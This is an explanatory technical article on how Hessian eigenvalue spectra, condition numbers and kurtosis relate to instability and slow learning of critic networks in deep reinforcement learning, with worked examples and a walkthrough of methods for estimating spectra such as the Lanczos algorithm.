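# Hessian Spectra and Conditioning as an Explanation of Instability and Poor Sample Efficiency in Deep Reinforcement Learning

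## The claim and the background it needs

Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks to make sequences of decisions by trial and error, using a numerical reward rather than correct answers. It has produced programs that play Atari games well and legged robots that learned to walk in a couple of hours. It also has a reputation for training runs that break down, and for often needing millions of interactions with the environment even when training succeeds.

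One explanation for both the instability and the poor sample efficiency of deep reinforcement learning concerns the loss function of the critic, the network that predicts future reward. On this account, the critic's loss curves far more sharply in a few directions than in the rest, which makes it hard to optimize. This property is called ill-conditioning. *XQC* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2025), a paper on simulated robot control, states the explanation most directly.

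### How a critic learns

An agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a physics simulator. At each time step it observes a state s, such as joint angles and velocities or the pixels on a screen, and takes an action a according to its policy, a rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. The environment returns a reward r and a next state s′. The return is the discounted sum of all rewards from that point on, in which a reward k steps in the future has weight γᵏ. The discount factor γ is usually just below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away has a weight of about 0.37.

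The critic's output, Q(s, a), is an estimate of the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Nobody can supply the correct values in advance. What the algorithm can use is a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of an action should equal the reward it brings plus γ times the value of whatever the agent does next. So the algorithm takes a recorded step (s, a, r, s′), forms the target

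y = r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action the policy would take in s′, and adjusts the critic's parameters to shrink the squared difference (y − Q(s, a))². The difference inside the brackets is the temporal-difference error. Because y contains the critic's own estimate at the next state, it is a bootstrapped target. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, borrow a textbook phrase for this: "learn a guess from a guess".

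*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of a corridor of three cells, with a reward of 1 for leaving at the far end and γ = 0.9. After one episode, only the last cell has a value, 1. In the second episode the middle cell gets 0.9 from its neighbour's estimate, and in the third the first cell gets 0.81. The values are stored in a table, so changing one entry leaves the others unchanged. A neural network shares its parameters across all states, so an update meant for one state also changes the estimates for many others, including the next-state estimates used in the targets.

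Two devices help control this process. One is the replay buffer, a store of past steps from which the algorithm draws random batches. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) gives three reasons for using it: each step can serve in many updates, random draws break up the strong correlation between consecutive steps, and the training data average over many past versions of the agent's behaviour. The buffer in that paper held the last million frames. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance fell severely when DeepMind researchers switched replay off in a later version of the same system.

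The other device is the target network, a delayed copy of the critic that supplies the Q(s′, a′) in the target. Some algorithms overwrite the copy at intervals. Others update it as a moving average of the critic's weights, for instance keeping 99.9% of the old copy at each step and mixing in 0.1% of the new weights. While the copy is fixed, the critic's task is ordinary least-squares regression, and *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) builds its theory on this point.

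Even so, both the targets and the inputs change during training. Labels in supervised learning exist before training begins, but here the targets change whenever the target network does, and they tend to grow as the agent improves. The inputs change because the agent collects its own data. Mnih and colleagues give the example of a game in which the critic rates "move left" highest, so the incoming data come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen until an update makes "move right" the highest-rated action and the data shift to the right. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call these two effects target non-stationarity and input non-stationarity, and consider them largely responsible for networks gradually losing the ability to learn.

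### Algorithms and components

Three algorithms recur in the research on critic curvature. DQN (deep Q-network), developed by Mnih and colleagues, suits games with few possible actions because its network outputs one value per action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest value. The 2015 version, which added the target network, beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of 49 Atari games.

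C51, from Bellemare and colleagues, predicts a probability for each of 51 evenly spaced possible returns, whereas DQN predicts a single number. To form a target, C51 takes the target network's distribution at the next state, shrinks it by the discount, shifts it by the reward, and projects the result back onto the same 51 returns (*Plasticine*, 2025).

Soft actor-critic (SAC) handles continuous actions, such as motor torques, by training a second network, the actor, to output the policy. Its objective adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. In the version described in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), two critics learn from a replay buffer with moving-average target networks, and the algorithm uses the lower of their estimates.

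An MSE critic learns a scalar value by minimizing squared error, as in DQN and the original SAC. A CE critic outputs a categorical distribution over returns, as in C51, and learns by minimizing cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

Designers also choose how to normalize the network. Batch normalization (BN) shifts and rescales each unit's signal to have zero mean and unit variance across the examples in a batch. Layer normalization (LN) does the same across the units of a layer, separately for each example. Weight normalization (WN) here means rescaling each layer's weights to a fixed norm after every update. If BN or LN directly follows a layer, WN does not change what the network computes, because BN and LN cancel any change in the overall size of that layer's weights.

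### Gradient descent, Adam and the Hessian

To minimize a loss L over parameters θ, gradient descent repeats the step θ ← θ − η∇L(θ). The gradient ∇L points in the direction of steepest increase, and the learning rate η scales the step. Most deep reinforcement learning uses a variant called Adam, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Compared with plain gradient descent, Adam therefore moves parameters with persistently large gradients less and those with tiny gradients more.

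The gradient describes the slope at a point. How quickly the slope changes nearby is the business of the second-order term in the expansion

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where δ is a small change in the parameters and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a critic the usual choice is to hold the targets fixed when taking those derivatives. Each eigenvector of H is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along that direction. The full set of eigenvalues is the spectrum. In neural networks most of them typically lie near zero, and a few outlier eigenvalues lie far from this bulk.

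The loss ½(100x² + y²) shows why the spectrum matters. It forms a long, narrow valley, with curvature 100 across the valley (x) and 1 along its floor (y). Each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies x by 1 − 100η and y by 1 − η. At η = 0.019, x changes sign at every step but its magnitude shrinks by a tenth, while y takes about 36 steps to halve. At η = 0.021, the magnitude of x grows by a tenth at every step and the loss grows without limit, even though y still shrinks. The threshold is 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, which is 0.02 here. If the curvature across the valley were 1000, the threshold would be 0.002, and at η = 0.0019 y would take about 365 steps to halve.

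So a single steep direction can make training diverge if the learning rate is too high for it, and a learning rate low enough to be safe slows progress in all other directions. Palenicek and colleagues motivate their work with a two-dimensional quadratic of this sort, and conjecture that something similar happens when a critic learns.

Adam can reduce the effect of bad conditioning because it divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's gradient. This largely evens out the steep and flat directions when the valley runs parallel to a parameter axis, as above. It helps much less when the valley runs diagonally, because every parameter then affects both directions and Adam rescales parameters one at a time. Palenicek and colleagues, who train with Adam, grant that its adaptivity helps but maintain that curvature still matters.

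### Instability and poor sample efficiency

The two troubles are easy to run together, and the explanation is supposed to cover both.

Training is unstable when the critic loss spikes, the predicted values diverge, or the returns collapse. *AdamO* (2026) reports an example from offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset. On tasks such as pen-human, in which a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen, the critic loss under Adam explodes while the score falls sharply. Klein and colleagues note that gradients tend to explode in the DeepMind Control Suite's Dog environment, a simulated animal with 38 action dimensions. Training can diverge without a neural network too. A counterexample from 1995, which Murphy reproduces, has seven states and a reward of zero everywhere, so a linear critic could represent the right answer exactly by setting its weights to zero. When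 the critic is trained with bootstrapped targets on data from a different policy, its weights instead grow without bound.

Sample efficiency is the return an agent reaches for a given number of environment steps. An agent can have poor sample efficiency even when its learning curve rises smoothly, if it rises too slowly. In 2018 Haarnoja and colleagues wrote that even relatively simple tasks could take millions of steps. Their four-legged robot learned to walk in 160,000 steps, or about two hours, while a robot hand took 300,000 steps and 20 hours to learn to turn a valve from camera images. Researchers compare algorithms either by the return at a fixed step count or by the area under the learning curve, which also distinguishes agents that reach the same final return at different speeds.

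Instability and poor sample efficiency can occur separately. On-policy algorithms, which need fresh data for nearly every update, tend to be stable but sample-inefficient. DDPG, an older off-policy relative of SAC, reuses its data but is notoriously hard to stabilize. Improving sample efficiency can also reduce stability. Taking more gradient steps per environment step can increase learning from the same data, but many algorithms degrade under this regime, and Klein and colleagues note that it makes SAC's gradients explode on Dog. Slow learning can also have causes unrelated to the optimizer, such as an agent that rarely finds the rewarding states.

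### The explanation as four premises

Spelled out, the argument from conditioning to returns needs four claims.

1. Common critics have badly conditioned Hessians with large outlier eigenvalues.
2. Such spectra make the optimizer in use slow or unstable.
3. Slow or unstable minimization of the critic loss lowers returns.
4. Designs that raise returns do so because they improve the spectrum.

Finding out whether common critics are badly conditioned requires measurement, and the answer may depend on the task, the network and the stage of training.

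For plain gradient descent on a fixed quadratic, a theorem links the Hessian's spectrum to the optimizer's behavior. A critic, however, learns with Adam on noisy batches, and its loss function changes as it learns. Researchers still rely on this link. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns the policy's loss, argues that a growing largest eigenvalue forces a smaller learning rate, except at the "edge of stability", a regime in which networks keep training at about the threshold curvature.

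The critic loss is only indirectly related to the return. The loss measures agreement with a target that is itself an estimate, so a critic can fit its targets closely and still be wrong about the returns. The policy can also pick a good action from inaccurate values, as long as the critic ranks the better action higher. A poor fit can still affect the return, though, because a critic that lags behind its targets gives the policy stale estimates, and the policy then collects data based on them.

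The claim about designs is causal, and it is the one that would make conditioning a useful guide to building agents. It is hard to establish because the designs change several things at once. Layer normalization before the final layer also caps the size of the critic's output for a given size of the final weights, which limits large overestimates. Cross-entropy on a distribution of returns also trains the network to predict more than the average return. In 2017, Bellemare and colleagues offered five possible reasons for C51's strong performance, one of which was that its loss is easier to minimize.

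## Largest eigenvalue, condition number and kurtosis

A critic with a million parameters has a million Hessian eigenvalues, too many to compare individually across networks and training steps. Palenicek and colleagues summarize each spectrum by its largest eigenvalue, condition number and kurtosis. On a quadratic loss, the largest eigenvalue limits how large the learning rate can be, and the condition number limits how fast gradient descent converges. Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from a few extreme values, and no comparable theorem connects it to training.

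### The largest eigenvalue and the learning rate

The stability threshold of 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue applies to any quadratic loss with a minimum at θ* and only positive eigenvalues. Write e = θ − θ* for the error in the parameters. The gradient is then He, so one step of gradient descent turns e into (I − ηH)e and multiplies the error along the i-th eigenvector by 1 − ηλᵢ. All of these factors lie between −1 and 1 only if

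η < 2/λ_max, or equivalently λ_max < 2/η.

λ_max is usually called sharpness. At a learning rate of 0.0003, which Palenicek and colleagues use for their critic, plain gradient descent would remain stable up to a sharpness of about 6,700. Momentum and Adam have different thresholds.

The limit describes the worst direction, and a given step may barely touch that direction. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, use a quantity called directional sharpness for the curvature along the step itself. For gradient descent it is a weighted average of the eigenvalues,

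λ_dir = Σ cᵢ²λᵢ / Σ cᵢ²,

where cᵢ is the component of the gradient along the i-th eigenvector. On a quadratic, the loss rises at the next step only if η exceeds 2/λ_dir. Since λ_dir can never exceed λ_max, the loss can fall while the learning rate is far too high.

The valley ½(100x² + y²) from the previous section has a sharpness of 100 and a learning-rate limit of 0.02. Suppose gradient descent starts at x = 0.001, y = 1, almost on the valley floor, where the directional sharpness λ_dir is only about 2, and uses η = 0.5. The first step cuts the loss from 0.50 to about 0.25 but multiplies x by −49, and the second step raises the loss to 288. In small image classifiers trained on the full dataset at every step, Kalra and colleagues saw sharpness climb gradually towards 2/η, while directional sharpness stayed nearly constant at first and then jumped.

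### The condition number and speed

The condition number κ is the largest absolute eigenvalue divided by the smallest. If all eigenvalues are positive, it is λ_max/λ_min, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the flattest.

Its link to speed comes from the fact that one learning rate has to serve every direction. The slowest direction shrinks by the factor max(|1 − ηλ_max|, |1 − ηλ_min|) per step. Raising η from a small value speeds up the flattest direction, until overshooting in the steepest direction becomes the bottleneck. The best compromise makes the two factors equal:

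ηλ_max − 1 = 1 − ηλ_min, so η = 2/(λ_max + λ_min).

Substituting this η into either factor gives (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (Zhao, Singh and Lucchi, 2024) starts from this textbook result. At κ = 10 the factor is 9/11, or about 0.82, and cutting the error a hundredfold takes about 23 steps. At κ = 100 it is 99/101, or about 0.98, and the same reduction takes about 230 steps. For large κ, it takes roughly 2.3κ steps.

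These figures assume that the error lies in the worst direction. For a loss with Hessian eigenvalues 1 and 10⁻⁶, κ is a million, but gradient descent with η = 1 removes an error wholly along the first direction in one step. An error along the second takes about 2.3 million steps to shrink a hundredfold, even with a learning rate just below the stability limit of 2. However, an error of size 1 in that flat direction adds only 0.0000005 to the loss, compared with 0.5 in the steep one, so the loss can be very low long before the parameters are near the minimum.

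Flat directions can contribute substantially to the loss of a real network. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, removed batch normalization from a ResNet-32, an image classifier, and found that eigenvalues in a small interval around zero accounted for almost half of the sum of the absolute eigenvalues. Each was tiny, but there were many, so the effect of slow progress along these directions adds up.

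Ghorbani and colleagues also trained two copies of a batch-normalized ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. One copy computed its normalization statistics from each batch, as is usual, and the other computed them from the whole dataset. The two copies had roughly the same largest eigenvalue throughout training, but the whole-dataset copy learned much more slowly, and its spectrum had strong outliers that the other's lacked. The largest eigenvalue alone is therefore not a measure of conditioning, because a large eigenvalue slows training only if other relevant eigenvalues are much smaller.

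κ and training speed did vary together in an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who removed different shares of a small ResNet's weights before training it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Very sparse networks trained more slowly and had higher condition numbers, measured on the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is closely related to the Hessian. Removing weights also makes a network less able to fit its data, so conditioning may not account for all of the slowdown. Zhao and colleagues caution that κ is a very local property, and that its value at initialization is hard to connect to the speed of a whole training run.

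### Kurtosis and the number of outliers

Kurtosis is the fourth central moment of the eigenvalues divided by their squared variance:

Kurt(λ) = [(1/n) Σ (λᵢ − λ̄)⁴] / [(1/n) Σ (λᵢ − λ̄)²]²,

where λ̄ is the mean of the n eigenvalues. The fourth power gives great weight to values far from the mean. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and some software subtracts that 3 before reporting the result. Palenicek and colleagues use kurtosis as a proxy for outliers.

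When a fraction p of the eigenvalues share one value and the rest share another, the kurtosis formula simplifies to 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, whatever the two values are. The table applies this to spectra of 1,000 eigenvalues.

| Spectrum | Largest eigenvalue | κ | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at 1, 999 at 0 | 1 | infinite | 998 |
| 10 at 1, 990 at 0 | 1 | infinite | 98 |
| 500 at 1, 500 at 0 | 1 | infinite | 1 |
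| 1 at 100, 999 at 1 | 100 | 100 | 998 |
| 500 at 100, 500 at 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 at 1.01, 999 at 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 998 |

Increasing the number of outliers from one to ten cuts the kurtosis to about a tenth without changing the sharpness, so a lower kurtosis can mean more outliers. The last row shows a bigger problem with using kurtosis as a sign of hard optimization. The loss in that row is almost perfectly conditioned, and gradient descent could cut its error by a factor of 200 in one step, yet the loss has the same kurtosis as one with κ = 100.

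Adding the same constant to every eigenvalue leaves the kurtosis unchanged. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, adds such a constant to the Hessian's eigenvalues if it applies to all parameters. Adding 0.01 to each eigenvalue in the first row would lower the condition number κ from infinity to 101 and leave the kurtosis at 998.

Kurtosis also depends on the size of the network. A single outlier among n otherwise equal eigenvalues gives a kurtosis of about n, so doubling the number of eigenvalues near zero roughly doubles the kurtosis without increasing the curvature in any direction. Comparisons of kurtosis make most sense between networks of about the same size, and alongside the full spectra.

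### The scale of the loss and of the weights

Multiplying a loss by a constant c multiplies every eigenvalue, and therefore sharpness, by c, but leaves κ and kurtosis unchanged. Writing the critic loss as (y − Q)² instead of ½(y − Q)² doubles the sharpness. Counting returns in units a tenth as large, and multiplying the critic's output by ten to match, raises sharpness a hundredfold. In both cases gradient descent would take the same path if the learning rate fell by the same factor, so stability depends on the product ηλ_max. Differences in scale especially affect comparisons between an MSE critic and a CE critic, because squared error has the units of squared reward and cross-entropy has no units. Some of any difference in sharpness may therefore come from the choice of units.

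The size of the weights has a similar effect in normalized networks. If BN or LN follows every layer, multiplying all the weights w by c leaves the output unchanged, so L(cw) = L(w). Differentiating both sides twice with respect to w gives c²H(cw) = H(w), so doubling the weights divides the Hessian by four. Lyu, Li and Arora (2022), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, note that scaling up the weights can make any minimum of such a network look arbitrarily flat. They instead propose spherical sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after rescaling the whole weight vector to length 1.

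The apparent flatness does not speed up training. Doubling the weights halves the gradient, and each step then turns a vector twice as long, so the direction of the weights changes a quarter as fast. This is why research on plain gradient descent often defines the effective learning rate as η/‖w‖². Palenicek and colleagues divide by ‖w‖ instead, which suits an optimizer such as Adam, whose steps hardly depend on the overall size of the gradient.

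In a fully scale-invariant network, κ and kurtosis would be safe from all this, because every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor. Most critics are only partly scale-invariant: their output layer, for instance, usually has no normalization after it. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, worked out what happens in that case. Call the scale-invariant weights u and the remaining parameters v. When u shrinks to αu, the Hessian becomes

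H(αu, v) = [ H_uu/α² , H_uv/α ; H_vu/α , H_vv ].

Shrinking the normalized weights to a tenth of their size multiplies the curvature among them by 100 and the cross terms by 10, and leaves the curvature among the other parameters unchanged. If each group has one direction, both directions start with curvature 1, and there are no cross terms, κ rises from 1 to 100 even though the network still computes the same function.

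Li and colleagues tested the effect by rescaling the normalized weights of a trained ResNet-50, and the top eigenvalue of the full Hessian rose steeply as the weights shrank. They also restate the stability limit ηλ_max ≤ 2 as a minimum weight norm, ‖u‖ ≥ √(ηρ/2), where ρ = ‖u‖²λ_max(H_uu) does not depend on the length of u.

This dependence on weight norm affects comparisons between critics with and without weight normalization (WN). Palenicek and colleagues found that their critic's weights grow during training unless the norm is fixed. This growth alone lowers the measured curvature of the normalized layers, so a critic without WN can look flatter than it would at a fixed norm.

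Networks without normalization have a scaling problem of their own if they use ReLU, which passes positive signals and blocks negative ones. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves the output unchanged. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) proves that such rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue at a minimum arbitrarily large, provided the Hessian there is not zero. The same happens in a critic with two weights, Q = w₁w₂, trained on a single recorded step with target y = 1 and loss ½(w₁w₂ − y)². At w₁ = w₂ = 1, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2 and 0. At w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1, the critic's output is still 1, but the eigenvalues are 100.01 and 0.

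*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes an entropy of the Hessian's eigenvalues as a measure that layer rescaling does not affect. The measure is meant to predict how well a network generalizes, and it gives no learning-rate limit like 2/λ_max.

### Zero eigenvalues

In the two-weight example, the smallest eigenvalue is 0 because any pair of weights whose product is 1 fits the target, and these pairs form a curve along which the loss has no curvature. This makes κ infinite. A matrix with a zero eigenvalue is called singular.

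Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, computed exact Hessians for small networks. In classifiers trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, the Hessian was "extremely singular" at the end of training, and adding hidden units increased the number of eigenvalues at zero. On a simpler task with two clusters of points, they tested networks with 18 to 434 parameters. Two eigenvalues stood apart from the rest at every size, and the extra parameters only increased the concentration around zero. The pattern was the same when they replaced cross-entropy with squared error. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) confirmed that adding parameters enlarges the bulk near zero, while changing the data affects only the outliers.

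Part of the explanation is a matter of counting. For squared error with a scalar output, the Hessian is the sum of two matrices:

H = (1/n) Σ ∇Qᵢ∇Qᵢᵀ + (1/n) Σ (Qᵢ − yᵢ)∇²Qᵢ.

The Gauss-Newton matrix has at most n nonzero eigenvalues, because each of the n recorded steps contributes one gradient vector to it. A critic with four hidden layers of 512 units has more than 786,000 weights between those layers alone, so with 10,000 recorded steps, at least 776,000 of the matrix's eigenvalues are zero. The other matrix in the Hessian's sum can make the corresponding eigenvalues of the Hessian nonzero, but it shrinks as the critic fits its targets.

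More data would not remove every zero eigenvalue. In *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021) proved under mild assumptions that a ReLU network with one hidden layer has at least one exactly flat direction for each active hidden unit. This is because scaling up the weights going into a unit and scaling down those coming out by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged.

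The Hessian of a CE critic is singular throughout training, whether or not the critic has fitted anything. The critic turns its outputs z₁, …, z_d into probabilities with the softmax function, exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Adding the same constant to every output multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. Adding a constant to all the output biases therefore leaves the loss unchanged. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2020) shows that this symmetry makes the corresponding direction an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue 0. The same is true of adding a constant to all the output weights attached to any one hidden unit. With 512 units in the last hidden layer, these symmetries produce 513 eigenvalues that are exactly zero. Unless weight decay or another penalty breaks the symmetry, the true κ of a CE critic is infinite, even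 if the critic trains easily.

These zeros do not harm optimization. The loss does not depend on the softmax directions, so the gradient has no component along them. Gradient descent on ½(100x² + y² + 0·z²) changes x and y exactly as it does on ½(100x² + y²). Zhao and colleagues therefore use a pseudo-condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest nonzero one, which is 100 here.

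It is hard to decide which eigenvalues count as zero. If the curvature along z were 10⁻⁹ instead of 0, the pseudo-condition number would jump from 100 to 10¹¹, with no visible change in the training curve. Singh and colleagues found many such tiny but nonzero eigenvalues in networks with nonlinear activations. In one small ReLU network, they kept only as many eigenvalues as their theory for linear networks predicts to be nonzero, and this changed the Hessian by just 0.002%. Rounding errors can also turn an exact zero into a tiny number. A finite κ for a large critic therefore depends on a cut-off or on the estimation method, and the published values come from an algorithm that estimates only a limited number of eigenvalues.

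### Negative eigenvalues

The derivation of (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) assumed that every eigenvalue is positive. Along a direction with a negative eigenvalue, the loss curves downward and the factor 1 − ηλ is greater than 1 for any learning rate. The distance from the stationary point then grows at every step, but this is not a failure, because the loss falls as the distance grows. The definition of κ uses absolute values, so a loss with eigenvalues 1 and −1 has κ = 1, the best possible value, even though it has no minimum. Sharpness can mislead in a different way because it is the largest eigenvalue, not the largest in absolute value, so it is 1 when the eigenvalues are 1 and −50.

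The two-weight critic shows how easily this can arise in reinforcement learning. Keep w₁ = w₂ = 1 and let only the target y move. The eigenvalues are then 3 − y and y − 1. At y = 1 the critic fits its target and κ is infinite. At y = 2 both eigenvalues are 1, so κ is 1. At y = 4 the eigenvalues are −1 and 3, so κ is 3, which looks harmless. But the whole gradient then points along the direction with negative curvature, so neither the limit 2/3 nor the contraction rate for κ = 3 describes the next gradient descent step. An update of the target network can therefore change κ by any amount, in either direction, before the critic's weights change.

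The Gauss-Newton matrix in the two-part formula for H has no negative eigenvalues, so any negative eigenvalues of H must come from the second matrix, in which the temporal-difference errors act as weights. Consistent with this, *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) reports that the sum of the negative eigenvalues grew in proportion to the training loss. A critic that keeps falling behind its moving targets should therefore keep more negative curvature than a classifier that has fitted its data.

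The amount of negative curvature varies even among classifiers. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun found negative eigenvalues of small magnitude after training, and *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) reports them in a network with 28 million parameters after hundreds of passes through the data. Ghorbani and colleagues saw large negative eigenvalues dominate at initialization and disappear within the first 1% of training. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection that their network could not fit perfectly, the negative eigenvalues at the end of training still had nearly the same total magnitude as the positive ones (0.434 against 0.449). In *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* (2025), Gabdullin describes networks whose spectra are mainly negative, attributes this to outside manipulation of the gradients, and concludes that an earlier method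 for judging networks by their Hessians does not apply to them.

Palenicek and colleagues observed that the Hessians of their critics, too, were not always positive definite, meaning that some eigenvalues were zero or negative. In critics with normalization, the loss can be independent of the scale of a layer's weights w. Kunin and colleagues show that, for such a layer, the gradient g with respect to w is perpendicular to w, and the Hessian H satisfies Hw = −g. Together these give wᵀHw = −wᵀg = 0, so the curvature along w is zero. If H had no negative eigenvalues, zero curvature along w would force Hw to be zero, but Hw equals −g. H must therefore have at least one negative eigenvalue whenever g is nonzero, which is the case for practically the whole of training.

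## Measuring the spectrum while an agent trains

A critic with 800,000 parameters, roughly the size of the one Palenicek and colleagues use, has a Hessian with 640 billion entries. Storing it in single precision would take about 2.6 terabytes, and computing all its eigenvalues exactly would take time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. Researchers therefore estimate the spectrum from the Hessian's products with a few chosen vectors, which they can compute without building the matrix.

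### Hessian-vector products

The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. Two gradients are enough to approximate it:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε.

For the valley ½(100x² + y²), the gradient is (100x, y). With v = (1, 1), the formula gives (100, 1), which is exactly H times v. The calculation uses only vectors with one entry per parameter, each 3.2 megabytes for the critic above, and takes about as much computation as two gradients.

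Automatic differentiation gives the same product without the approximation. The software computes the gradient, takes its dot product with v, and differentiates the result with v held constant: Hv = ∇(∇L·v). Ghorbani and colleagues do this, and Palenicek and colleagues adapted their procedure.

The two-gradient version needs a well-chosen ε, because a large one averages the curvature over too wide a region and a small one magnifies rounding errors. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) tested several values on Pythia-160M, a small language model. The spectrum had clear outlier eigenvalues for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² it looked like that of a random matrix, with no clear outliers.

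### Power iteration and Hutchinson's trace estimate

Power iteration is the simplest way to estimate the largest eigenvalue. It starts from a random vector and repeats v ← Hv/‖Hv‖. Each multiplication scales the component along the i-th eigenvector by λᵢ, so the direction with the largest absolute eigenvalue gradually dominates, and vᵀHv approaches that eigenvalue. One step shrinks the second component a hundredfold relative to the first if the two largest eigenvalues are 100 and 1, but the same reduction takes about 460 steps if they are 100 and 99.

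Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may not be the sharpness. If a Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −50, it converges to −50, although the sharpness is 1. For this reason, *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), a study of fine-tuning in language models, uses the Lanczos algorithm instead. Finding the eigenvalue with the smallest absolute value by power iteration requires multiplying by the inverse of H, which means solving a linear system at every step. This is slow when κ is large and impossible when H is singular.

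Hutchinson's method estimates the trace, the sum of all eigenvalues. Draw a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and compute

vᵀHv = Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ.

The product vᵢvⱼ is always 1 when i = j and averages zero otherwise, so the expected value of vᵀHv is the sum of the diagonal entries of H, or its trace. Averaging over several random vectors reduces the error. The trace alone is a poor guide to conditioning, since eigenvalues of 100 and −100 cancel. The same vectors can also estimate the sum of the squared eigenvalues, because ‖Hv‖² averages to the trace of H².

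### The Lanczos algorithm

Power iteration discards every vector except the last. The Lanczos algorithm uses all of them:

1. Scale a random vector to length 1 and call it q₁.
2. At step j, compute z = Hqⱼ and record αⱼ = qⱼᵀz.
3. Subtract from z its components along qⱼ and all earlier vectors. Record the length of the remainder as βⱼ, and divide the remainder by βⱼ to get qⱼ₊₁.
4. After m steps, form an m × m matrix T with the α's on its diagonal and the β's directly above and below it. The eigenvalues of T are the Ritz values, which approximate eigenvalues of H.

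Suppose H is diagonal with eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.01, so that κ is 10,000, and the start is q₁ = (1, 1, 1)/√3. Then Hq₁ = (100, 1, 0.01)/√3 and α₁ = 101.01/3 = 33.67. Subtracting 33.67q₁ leaves (66.33, −32.67, −33.66)/√3, which has length β₁ = 46.904. Dividing by this length gives q₂ ≈ (0.816, −0.402, −0.414), and from it α₂ = 66.825. The matrix after two steps is

T = [ 33.67 , 46.904 ; 46.904 , 66.825 ],

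with eigenvalues of about 99.995 and 0.500. The larger one is already within 0.005% of the true value. The smaller one lies between 1 and 0.01 and matches neither, so dividing the two gives a κ of 200, a fiftieth of the true value. The table adds some variations.

| Eigenvalues of H | True κ | Start | Steps | Ritz values | Estimated κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 1, 0.01 | 10,000 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 33.67 | 1 |
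| 100, 1, 0.01 | 10,000 | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 99.995, 0.500 | 200 |
| 100, 1, 0.01 | 10,000 | (1, 1, 3) | 2 | 99.991, 0.107 | 930 |
| 100, 1, 0.01 | 10,000 | either | 3 | 100, 1, 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 100, 1, −1 | 100 | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 99.98, −0.020 | 5,000 |

A third step makes the answer exact because H has only three eigenvalues. With 800,000 parameters, nobody runs enough steps for that.

### From Ritz values to a density

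Each Ritz value θᵢ has a weight ωᵢ, the square of the first entry in the matching unit eigenvector of T. In the two-step example the weights are 0.333 and 0.667, as expected if the lower Ritz value represents two of the three eigenvalues. The weighted Ritz values approximate a distribution in which each eigenvalue has weight (q₁·uᵢ)², where uᵢ is its eigenvector. For a random starting vector q₁, this weight is 1/n on average, so the distribution matches the true spectrum on average.

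Stochastic Lanczos quadrature, the method behind the published critic spectra, turns this into a smooth curve. It runs m Lanczos steps from each of k random starts, replaces each Ritz value by a narrow bell curve N of variance σ², and averages over the starts:

φ(t) = (1/k) Σᵣ Σᵢ ωᵢᵣ N(t; θᵢᵣ, σ²).

Ghorbani and colleagues used m = 90, k = 10 and σ² = 10⁻⁵. They checked the method on a classifier with 15,910 parameters, for which they could compute every eigenvalue, and the total area between the estimated and exact curves was about 0.0012. This is strong evidence that the method recovers the overall shape of the density, but not that it recovers the smallest eigenvalue. The bell curves have a standard deviation of about 0.003, so the estimate can't distinguish an eigenvalue of 10⁻³ from one of 10⁻⁹.

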